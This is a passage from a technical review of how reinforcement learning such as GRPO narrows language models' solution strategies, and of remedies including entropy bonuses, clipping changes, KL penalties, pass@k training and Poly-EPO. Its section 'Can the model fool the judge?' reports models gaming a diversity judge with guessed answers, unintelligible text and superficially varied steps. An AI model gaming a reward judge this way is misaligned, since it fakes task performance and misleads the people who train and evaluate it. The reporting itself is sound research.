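Both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning could reduce coverage. SFT on ordinary solutions, without any reinforcement learning, lowered pass@128 about as much as GRPO did. SFT on varied solutions avoided this loss, but GRPO then erased the benefit, leaving the model with the same number of strategies as one never trained on the varied solutions. When Moussa and colleagues kept training on those solutions throughout GRPO, the model produced 9.1 strategies.

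When GRPO and three variants were applied directly to the base model, the trained models retained only 34% to 39% of its correct strategies. Some of the missing strategies may be rare rather than lost, since a second sample from the base model would also miss a few. Still, the loss is hard to reconcile with the 93% of diversity that Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept, unless the results depend heavily on how much the models learned and how diversity was measured.

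Other studies find that the benefits of varied SFT last. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared models trained on equal numbers of either varied or similar solutions from the same pool, then given the same reinforcement learning. On puzzle types absent from SFT, the version of Olmo 3 trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the version trained on similar ones. Across the whole test, it alone solved 1,133 questions, while the other version alone solved 53. In a separate test where a single model had written every solution, the gain was 3.4 to 6.2 points over ten mathematics benchmarks.

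Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT on varied solutions gives reinforcement learning more problems with both right and wrong rollouts. Their direct evidence is thin. Of 64 problems, 33 had mixed results before any SFT, 35 after SFT on varied solutions, and 30 after SFT on similar ones. The comparison is also extreme, because the similar solutions all came from one dense cluster. Selecting varied solutions gave relative gains in average score of 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and other simple or resource-intensive alternatives.

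*TailSFT* (2026) likewise reports that SFT checkpoints with higher coverage still had a higher pass@16 after the same GRPO training in four of five comparisons. In programming, these checkpoints had lower single-attempt accuracy than ordinary SFT checkpoints before GRPO but higher accuracy after it.

These findings are compatible with those of Moussa and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Varied SFT can teach a model to solve more problems, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen one method for each problem. The model would solve more problems but keep few alternative methods for each one. The source of the solutions may matter too. Zhang and colleagues used solutions from other models, which could teach new skills, while Moussa and colleagues used the base model's own solutions.

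### What experiment would separate the causes?

A decisive experiment would start with copies of one base model. Some would go straight to reinforcement learning. The rest would first get supervised fine-tuning (SFT), some with one solution per problem and others with several, using the same problems and the same number of examples. Each SFT copy would then continue with either reinforcement learning or more SFT. Researchers would compare the copies at equal accuracy and count the approaches among correct rollouts after every stage, including approaches that appear only in the traces. The experiment would need several random seeds, because chance can decide which approach comes to dominate.

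None of these studies did all of this. Moussa and colleagues came closest, but they did not report strategy counts after SFT alone or test GRPO after SFT on ordinary solutions. Zhou and Li varied the number of solutions and used a task with a complete list of answers, so measuring solution coverage after their final GRPO run would provide much of the missing evidence.

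## Can changes to the update rule or the choice of problems keep exploration alive?

Developers can try to slow the narrowing while still giving a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. They can add a bonus for varied token choices, change how much an update shifts the probabilities of particular tokens, penalise drift from the starting model, or treat problems differently by difficulty. Several of these remedies raise pass@k by a few points with little loss of single-attempt accuracy. But the studies rarely counted approaches, so they provide much more evidence about how many problems a model can solve than about how many ways it can solve each one.

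### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds a term to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H$$

Here $H$ is the average token entropy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus moves probability from dominant tokens to less likely ones, regardless of what those tokens mean.

Suppose a model working on the counting problem chooses subtraction over blocks 90% of the time, and later writes "so" instead of "thus" 90% of the time. Making either choice 50/50 raises the entropy at that position from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, so the bonus rewards both changes equally. A trace contains hundreds of choices of wording and perhaps one choice of approach, so most of the added entropy will probably go into wording. Some of it can also do harm. If the bonus leaves a 0.1% chance of a ruinous token at each of 1,000 positions, only 37% of traces will avoid them all.

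Jin and colleagues found the size of the bonus hard to set. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the bonus reduced the entropy collapse, but at 0.002, entropy kept climbing late in training. Across four settings of $\alpha$, including zero and a negative value, the variety of short word sequences in the model's responses followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. This confirms that the bonus makes wording more varied, but it does not test whether the model's approaches vary.

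They also compared a range of remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. The adaptive bonus switches on only when entropy falls below a target.

| Training | Token entropy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
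| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| No clipping | 0.07 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Limits on high-covariance tokens (Clip-Cov) | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Only tokens with positive advantages | 0.01 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only tokens with negative advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
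| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Random removal of some positive updates | 0.06 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems, and solving one more problem on either raises the average pass@64 by 0.67 points, so most gaps between remedies amount to a few problems. One of the simplest changes, making one update per batch of rollouts instead of four, scored higher on pass@64 than every remedy in the table except Clip-Cov, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

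### Asymmetric clipping

GRPO's clipping rule holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and the rule compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the batch. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a correct rollout gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while one that starts at 0.5 can reach 0.6. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

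DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The rare token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. The difference from the old rule is small but compounds. If every batch pushed the token to its limit, it would reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The token's probability can still exceed the limit, either because a single update overshoots it or because updates to other tokens change the shared parameters.

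The lower limit slows the fall in probability of rare tokens in wrong rollouts. When Jin and colleagues loosened this limit instead, to 0.28, pass@64 dropped to 67.8%, slightly below its value before training.

Raising the upper clipping limit greatly increased entropy but changed results little. In the table, entropy ended at 0.54 instead of 0.02, while pass@64 rose by 2.5 points and pass@1 fell by one point. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, trained the same model on the same dataset and found that single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 44.7%. Neither study counted how many different approaches the model used. Asymmetric clipping also cannot help an approach that is missing from the group of rollouts.

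### Changing the weight of particular tokens

Hao and colleagues worked out which updates lower entropy. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the sampled token, $A$ its advantage and $H$ the entropy at that position. The update changes entropy in approximately the direction of

$$-A\,(\log \pi + H)$$

The covariance formula also implies that entropy falls when training reinforces a common token or penalises a rare one, and rises in the other two cases. A token counts as common here if its probability is above $e^{-H}$. In the earlier example of a model deciding whether to stop, this threshold is 0.45, so stopping (0.7) is common and the new approach (0.1) is rare.

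Models sample likely tokens most often, so updates from correct rollouts mostly reinforce those tokens and lower entropy. Jin and colleagues found support for this in separate runs that used only positive or only negative advantages. Their remedy, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens from correct rollouts by a weight between 0 and 1. In the most accurate version, the weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after any step where entropy is above 0.2, and otherwise falls by 0.05. This version scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on pass@1 and 1.9 points higher on pass@64.

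Careful targeting may not matter much, because randomly cancelling a small share of the positive updates gave almost the same pass@64. Higher entropy did not protect instruction following, a skill outside mathematics. On a test of that skill, pass@64 fell from 80.5% before training to 70.4% with ordinary GRPO, and to about 66% with either reweighting or the higher clipping limit.

Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update would change entropy and shrinks the updates with the largest effects. If $\Omega$ is the estimated change, the weight is

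$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right)$$

STEER sets $\alpha$ so that the token with the largest effect on entropy in a batch keeps 70% of its update. A token with half that effect keeps 84%. The formula ignores the direction of the effect, so STEER damps rises in entropy as well as falls.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average single-attempt accuracy was 48.6% with STEER and 44.2% with GRPO. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 45.2% with STEER and 42.9% with GRPO, and on programming tasks the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. STEER also had the highest pass@256, pass@512 and pass@1024 of the methods compared on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. These gains are larger than those from most entropy remedies, but Hao and colleagues did not sort solutions by approach. STEER gives a synonym and a change of method the same weight if their estimated effects on entropy are equal.

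Their estimate also tracked real entropy changes better than the covariance estimate of Cui and colleagues, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 compared with 0.04 to 0.08. Yu and colleagues found the covariance formula very accurate, but they tested it on changes between checkpoints, while Hao and colleagues looked at individual training steps.

### What a penalty for drifting away should do

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the model $\pi$ moves away from its starting version $\pi_0$:

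$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This direction, which averages over the trained model's own responses, is the reverse KL. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus over whole responses plus a reward for responses that are likely under the starting model.

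Right-or-wrong rewards alone, as noted earlier, do not determine how a model should divide its probability among correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the penalty settles the matter, because the penalised objective has a single best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Every correct response gets the same multiplier, so the best policy keeps the starting model's ratios between correct approaches. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, this policy converges to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

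The two-approach example from the section on concentration shows the difference. To make a 90% success rate optimal, $\beta$ has to be about 0.38.

| | A | B | Wrong work | A : B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| After training without a penalty | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Best policy with the penalty | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 3 |

A smaller $\beta$ raises the success rate further and leaves the ratio at 3, so in theory even a very weak penalty prevents narrowing among correct approaches.

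### Why the penalty often fails

One explanation is that the optimal policy is itself too narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one correct approach starts out a thousand times likelier than another, it is still a thousand times likelier under the optimal policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. Unequal rewards narrow the policy further. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a common setting, a response that earns 0.1 more than an initially equally likely alternative ends up about $10^{43}$ times more probable. This could matter when developers add small bonuses for brevity or format.

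However, when all correct answers earn the same reward, this argument explains only why training does not widen the model's range. At the optimum, every correct response is at least as likely as it was before training, so no correct approach would disappear and pass@k would not fall. "Designed to mode collapse" overstates that case. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward itself, raising it for correct answers that the starting model rarely gives.

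Dymetman agrees that the filtered model is the right target but argues that a neural network may not be able to represent it. A network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but to produce all correct answers in the right proportions it must coordinate its choices throughout the response. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, even a small gain in correctness outweighs staying close to that model, which favours concentrated policies.

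Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct when the first and last symbols match. In the trained model, each symbol depends only on the previous one, so the model cannot compare the last with the first. It placed 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when $\beta$ was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when $\beta$ was 0.1.

The model's limits explain why it stopped producing the other six correct sequences, but not why it ended up producing only 000. The model can vary its first symbol and still always be right by copying that symbol twice. A suitable mixture of the three copying sequences therefore earns as much reward as 000 alone and stays closer to the starting model, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every $\beta$. The optimiser cannot have reached the best available policy.

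A simpler explanation is that a weak penalty acts too slowly. Sinha and colleagues say that the KL term merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. In the middle row of the table, continued training raises the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of 0.07. A penalty with $\beta$ at 0.001 lowers it at a rate of about 0.0004, nearly 200 times more slowly. The penalty would outweigh the upward push once the model almost never failed, but a real run would probably end long before the ratio returned to 3.

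The code may not apply the intended penalty either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual implementation gives a biased gradient for the reverse KL. Another way of coding the penalty has an expected gradient of zero, so on average it does nothing. In the paper's experiments, models trained with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

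### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

The forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the starting model's responses instead. It becomes large when the trained model gives almost no probability to a response the starting model would write, so researchers call it mass-covering. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the reverse KL for speeding up the loss of diversity and recommend the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative.

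GX-Chen and colleagues reject the theory behind this recommendation. The best policy under a forward penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. All correct answers again get the same multiplier, so the ratios between them stay as they were. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the change of reward that makes the forward and reverse optima identical.

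The direction of the KL penalty can still matter during training because the two directions use different samples. Training estimates the reverse KL from the current model's rollouts, which give no direct signal about an approach that has stopped appearing in them. A forward KL penalty uses the starting model's responses, which still contain that approach, so it makes the approach more likely again.

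To put this into practice, Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem before training. Where the starting model got at least six or seven of the eight right, depending on the model, they trained on its stored correct responses with the forward KL or JS divergence. They trained on the remaining problems for reward alone. The forward KL version amounts to rehearsing the model's own correct solutions, so the results reflect rehearsal and the split between problems as well as the direction of the divergence.

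The first three results columns are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write SQL database queries, and the last is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics. The mathematics columns show pass@k averaged over several benchmarks, with *k* between 8 and 64.

| Training | SQL, one answer | SQL, pass@16 | Maths after SQL training | Maths after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
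| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 68.0% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| JS divergence | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 70.7% |

On the SQL task, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally, and neither restored pass@16 to its starting level. They differed greatly in mathematics after SQL training, where forward KL prevented the forgetting that occurred with reverse KL. This conflicts with the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which argues that reverse KL preserves prior knowledge because it can shift one group of responses without disturbing another.

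Other comparisons also disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL much better, but measured drift from a modified copy of the current model instead of from the starting model. The reference distribution, the problems and the source of the samples probably matter at least as much as the direction of the KL.

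Li, Zhou and colleagues report that the reverse KL produced one style of solution and the forward KL several, but they otherwise relied on pass@k rather than counting approaches. The best such count for a similar form of rehearsal is in *EliteReplay*, where rehearsal tripled the number of strategies that remained after GRPO. Rehearsal can also be overdone. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied both the reward and the JS penalty to every problem, pass@16 on the SQL task rose to 76.6%, but single-answer accuracy dropped to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

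### Treating problems differently

A uniform penalty restrains the model as much on easy problems, where becoming more certain is useful, as on problems where correct solutions are rare. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that most of the loss in pass@k occurs on borderline problems, which the starting model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so interference from other problems may remove the rare solution before GRPO can reinforce it.

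Zhou's method draws eight samples from the starting model for each problem. If any is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If all eight fail, a reverse KL penalty replaces the GRPO loss and keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on that problem. (Zhou calls this direction "forward", unlike the other papers.) The test is crude, because a problem that the starting model solves 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing a correct sample and so not getting the penalty.

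Over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems, the method averaged 29.0% on pass@1 and 73.0% on pass@256, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for GRPO. The starting model scored 10.2% and 69.1%. Zhou also ran several alternatives once each.

| Change to GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
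| Stop at step 300 instead of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Protect a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Leave out the problems that failed the test | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Protect the problems that failed the test | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The entropy bonus and the uniform penalty raised coverage but lowered accuracy. Stopping early raised coverage by almost two points without lowering accuracy, and protecting selected problems improved both. It is not obvious why limiting how much a model changes on hard problems should make its first attempts more accurate. Zhou measured coverage and entropy but did not sort solutions by method.

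These results need replication, because some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 borderline problems in a diagnostic set of 3,000, but gives the total number of lost problems, which should include the borderline ones, as only 201. Zhou's averages for the starting model and for GRPO also match, to the decimal, the figures that Yue and colleagues reported before training and after 150 steps of their own run. Zhou trained for 1,000 steps, so such a close match would be very unlikely by chance.

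Researchers also disagree about which problems need protection. Zhou protects the hardest and trains freely on the rest, while Li, Zhou and colleagues do roughly the reverse. In the overtraining experiments described earlier, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that training only on problems the model already solved at least sometimes tended to lower pass@256, and more so as the success rate rose. These findings are compatible if most of the damage from training on one problem falls on others. A model can safely become more certain on a problem it already solves well, but the same updates can erase a rare solution to another problem unless something preserves it. On that view, rare solutions need protection, which a developer could provide by rehearsing old answers, limiting how much the model changes on borderline problems, or making fewer updates on problems it has already mastered.

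## Can a model be rewarded for trying different approaches?

A developer can also change the reward so that a rollout scores higher if it differs from other rollouts. The developer then has to decide what counts as different. A program can easily compare final answers, but two methods can give the same answer. Comparing strategies measures breadth better, but a person or another model has to read the solutions. The developer can instead reward a set of rollouts if any of them succeeds, so that training favours variety only if it helps.

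### Bonuses for unusual answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct answers that two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, gave to each training problem over a whole reinforcement learning run. They compared these counts with those from equally large samples from the starting models. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but eventually they had solved fewer than the starting models. They also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had never solved.

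This suggests interference between problems, because GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem whose rollouts all fail. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. Their evidence is weakened because the trained and starting models leave different problems unsolved, and because a model that makes fewer careless slips will also give fewer distinct wrong answers.

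Their remedy adds a bonus to the advantage, based on the number of times $N(x,a)$ that answer $a$ has appeared for problem $x$:

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

The bonus is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 for an answer with a count of 4 and 0.1 for an answer with a count of 100. It is then multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model. A model could earn the bonus by keeping the same reasoning and changing only the answer, so the researchers exclude the final answer's tokens from the update.

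The bonus helped during training but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to answers it has already found to be wrong, so they subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer loses reward once it has appeared more than four times. Another version ignores past answers and penalises a rollout for every other rollout in its group that gives the same answer.

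The table shows results after training on the harder of the two datasets, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs. "Best" is the highest pass@32 at any checkpoint.

| Training | Llama, final pass@1 | Llama, final pass@32 | Llama, best pass@32 | Qwen, final pass@1 | Qwen, final pass@32 | Qwen, best pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 47.4% | 39.9% | 58.0% | 62.7% |
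| History bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 44.8% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 59.4% | 63.1% |

Both methods improved the final models. But plain GRPO had reached about the same pass@32 earlier in training and then lost much of it, so stopping early would have preserved more coverage than either bonus did. The evidence for the history bonus is stronger on single-attempt accuracy, where it beat GRPO's best checkpoint as well as its final one.

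The extra variety was almost entirely in wrong answers. In groups of eight, the penalty for repeats raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. More varied wrong answers may help a model find the right one eventually, but they are not evidence that it is using more methods.

The counting problem from the first section shows that answers can be a poor proxy for methods. Subtraction and blocks both give 800, so a rollout that switches to blocks counts as a repeat. A rollout that uses subtraction again but mistakenly gets 790 earns the bonus.

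### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues, whose equations showed how the commoner of two correct approaches pulls ahead, propose to cancel the cause directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for outcome $o$ by its share of the group, $\hat p(o)$, with a floor $\epsilon$ to prevent extreme values:

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\epsilon)}$$

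A common outcome still gets more updates, but each is proportionally smaller. In the idealised model without a floor, the log-ratio of two outcomes now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(r_i-r_j)-(p_i-p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

If two outcomes are equally good, the first term is zero and the second moves their probabilities closer together. In the earlier example, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.10, ordinary training raises the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of 0.07, while the scaled reward lowers it at a rate of 1.4. Training with the scaled reward settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which in this example is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for wrong outcomes.

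Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of three tasks where a program can list every valid answer. The tasks are to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, reconstruct block structures from a top-down view, and find logical expressions that fit given data. The team trained Gemma 3 4B and measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in its samples.

| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
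|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on a measure that needs no judge, but the comparison leaves out the starting model, so it does not show how much of that model's range each method preserved. The 43.9% also comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor. With the same floor, recovery was 42.0% for groups of eight, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64, an erratic pattern that the theory does not explain.

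The method also preserves variety only in what it counts. In the grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, it kept both in use, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, counting by answer has no effect. Every correct rollout has the same $\hat p$ and every wrong one still earns zero, so the advantages are unchanged once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The method can't help a rare outcome that is missing from the group. A developer could count strategies instead of answers, but would first need a way to recognise a strategy.

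### Rewarding a set of attempts

A different idea is to train for pass@k directly. Suppose that a set of $k$ rollouts earns 1 if at least one is correct. A correct rollout makes a difference only if the other $k-1$ all fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Any of the $k$ rollouts could be the one that makes the difference, so

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

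Training for pass@1 follows $\nabla p$, the gradient of the model's success rate on a problem. The new objective multiplies this gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the same quantity that explained why further training on a well-solved problem cannot raise pass@k. This gives hard problems more weight and nearly solved ones almost none. For $k=4$, the multiplier is 3.9 when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%.

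Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, put this into practice by transforming the rewards of a whole batch of rollouts. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, started with a simpler procedure. They split the rollouts into groups of $k$, give each group the highest reward of any member, and pass the group's advantage on to all its members. They then replace the random grouping with an exact average over all possible groups. If $N_-$ of the $N$ rollouts are wrong, the average group reward is

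$$\bar R = 1-\binom{N_-}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$. The next table applies this to 16 rollouts with $k=4$.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | pass@4, correct | pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.73 | −0.12 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.61 | −0.20 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
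| 13 | +0.48 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |

With 13 correct rollouts, every group of four contains a success and the problem drops out of training.

In each row, the ratio between the correct and wrong advantages is the same under both objectives, so training for pass@k changes how much weight each problem gets but not which rollouts it favours. Two correct methods get equal credit, and the more common one still increases its lead. For a single problem, the idealised equations give the same ratio of A to B under both objectives at any given success rate. Any protection for breadth comes from training less on a problem once the model solves it fairly often, which also limits the damage to other problems.

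Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles. With ordinary training, pass@k barely rose and pass@1 stalled late in the run. Pass@k kept rising when they trained for it directly, and pass@1 also improved somewhat. They also tried regrouping 32 rollouts at random, so that each could appear in several groups. This matched the pass@k of a version that used 128 rollouts without reuse, with about a quarter of the theoretical compute.

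### Where the pass@k signal disappears

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration but is a poor objective for encouraging exploration. Its gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a positive number, so when no rollout succeeds, both are zero. When a model is certain of its answer to each problem, $k$ attempts do no better than one, so pass@k equals pass@1. Pass@k therefore gives the model no incentive to explore in the cases where exploration is most needed.

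The problem is worst where the multiplier is largest. At a success rate of 2% and $k=8$, the multiplier is about 6.9, but 85% of groups of eight contain no success, by the calculation Aphale and Liu used for their failing run. *POPE* (2026) describes an attempt to use pass@k training on hard problems to stop progress on some problems from making successes rarer on others, but this depends on sampling enough successes.

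A very large $k$ does not help. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, there seems to be almost no room to raise pass@256 on that problem, by the saturation argument of Chen, Zheng and colleagues. Problems with no successful rollouts provide no reward signal.

A pass@k objective also gives no credit for trying a new approach if the answer is wrong. For sets of $n$ rollouts, a correct rollout has an average advantage of $(1-p)^n$ and a wrong one has $-p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is never positive. If a model tries blocks for the first time and makes an arithmetic mistake, training discourages the attempt just as it discourages a mistake in the usual subtraction.

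### Rewarding different strategies

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward the variety of strategies in a set as well as its accuracy. For each problem, the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Base, produces eight rollouts. A second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, acts as a judge and sorts them into clusters by reasoning strategy. Its instructions are to ignore wording, arithmetic mistakes and the final answer. The algorithm then forms all 70 possible sets of four rollouts and scores each set as

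$$f=\text{average reward}\times\frac{\text{number of distinct clusters}}{4}$$

Each set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all 70 sets. A rollout's advantage is the average advantage of the 35 sets that contain it, and these rollout advantages are then used in an ordinary GRPO-style update.

Suppose six of eight rollouts on the counting problem use subtraction, five of them correctly. Another uses blocks and gets the right answer, and the last tries to list remainders and gets a wrong answer. The table compares the resulting advantages with plain ones, which are the reward minus the group average.

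| Rollout | Plain advantage | Poly-EPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, correct | +0.25 | +0.098 |
| Remainders, wrong | −0.75 | +0.027 |
| Subtraction, correct (five rollouts) | +0.25 | −0.009 |
| Subtraction, wrong | −0.75 | −0.080 |

Training makes the new method more likely even though it fails, and makes the familiar, successful method slightly less likely. The score is accuracy multiplied by variety, so its average over sets depends on whether the two occur in the same sets as well as on how much there is of each. A wrong rollout can therefore gain probability because of the correct rollouts in its set.

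If a bonus between 0 and 1 is instead added to each rollout's own reward with weight $\lambda$, a wrong rollout is reinforced only if its bonus exceeds the average bonus by more than $p/\lambda$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, this is impossible once the model succeeds more than half the time.

Poly-EPO also continues to train the model when all eight rollouts are correct, a case where GRPO has no effect. The score still varies with the number of strategies, so training continues to favour rarer methods on a problem the model has mastered. If all eight fail, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing, however original the attempts were.

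### What Poly-EPO achieved

Orney and colleagues trained for 850 steps on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested on six harder sets, including AIME 2026. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus an additive bonus based on the same clusters. Poly-EPO's pass@k was up to 20% higher. The starting model overtook both alternatives with as few as 32 attempts. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many rollouts, worked at least as well with Poly-EPO, even though its answers were more varied.

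The number of strategies among correct rollouts began to fall after about 200 training steps under GRPO, stayed roughly constant under the additive bonus, and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. Rollouts from the Poly-EPO model also diverged from one another earlier in the text. This fits the evidence that models lose many alternatives near the start of a trace, although rollouts that differed early only in wording would give the same result.

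A smaller test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a different judge. The task was to multiply numbers by breaking up the factors. GRPO quickly settled on one successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. The paper reports a similar result for finding pairs of numbers that satisfy an equation, but each new pair counted as a new strategy, so that test measured variety of answers.

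The improvement in pass@k is the stronger evidence on mathematics, because it does not depend on the judge. The judge that counted the strategies also determined the reward, so some of the increase in strategies could come from the model learning what that judge treats as different. The comparison with GRPO is also confounded by a difference in the loss, which the GRPO runs divided by each rollout's own length and Poly-EPO divided by a fixed maximum. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about traces many times that length.

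### Can the model fool the judge?

An unusual failure can receive a positive advantage, so training could reinforce nonsense. Orney and colleagues found that models sometimes learned to guess an answer without working through the problem, or to write unintelligible text. They told the judge to put such responses into a reserved "cluster 100", which does not count towards a set's variety.

The reserved cluster prevents the model from being rewarded for nonsense, which is the crudest way to seem different. But the judge must also put solutions there that write code instead of doing the mathematics, so the rule can exclude a real approach, such as the code that worked better than ordinary language on Minerva.

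Subtler gaming is harder to rule out, as Orney and colleagues acknowledge. The judge counts two solutions as different if they differ in overall strategy or in the technique used at any key step, so a model could raise its count of different solutions by varying small steps within one plan. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that AI judges also have biases, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order of the options. Longer traces will make judging harder, because the judge has to read all the rollouts together.

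### What counts as a real difference?

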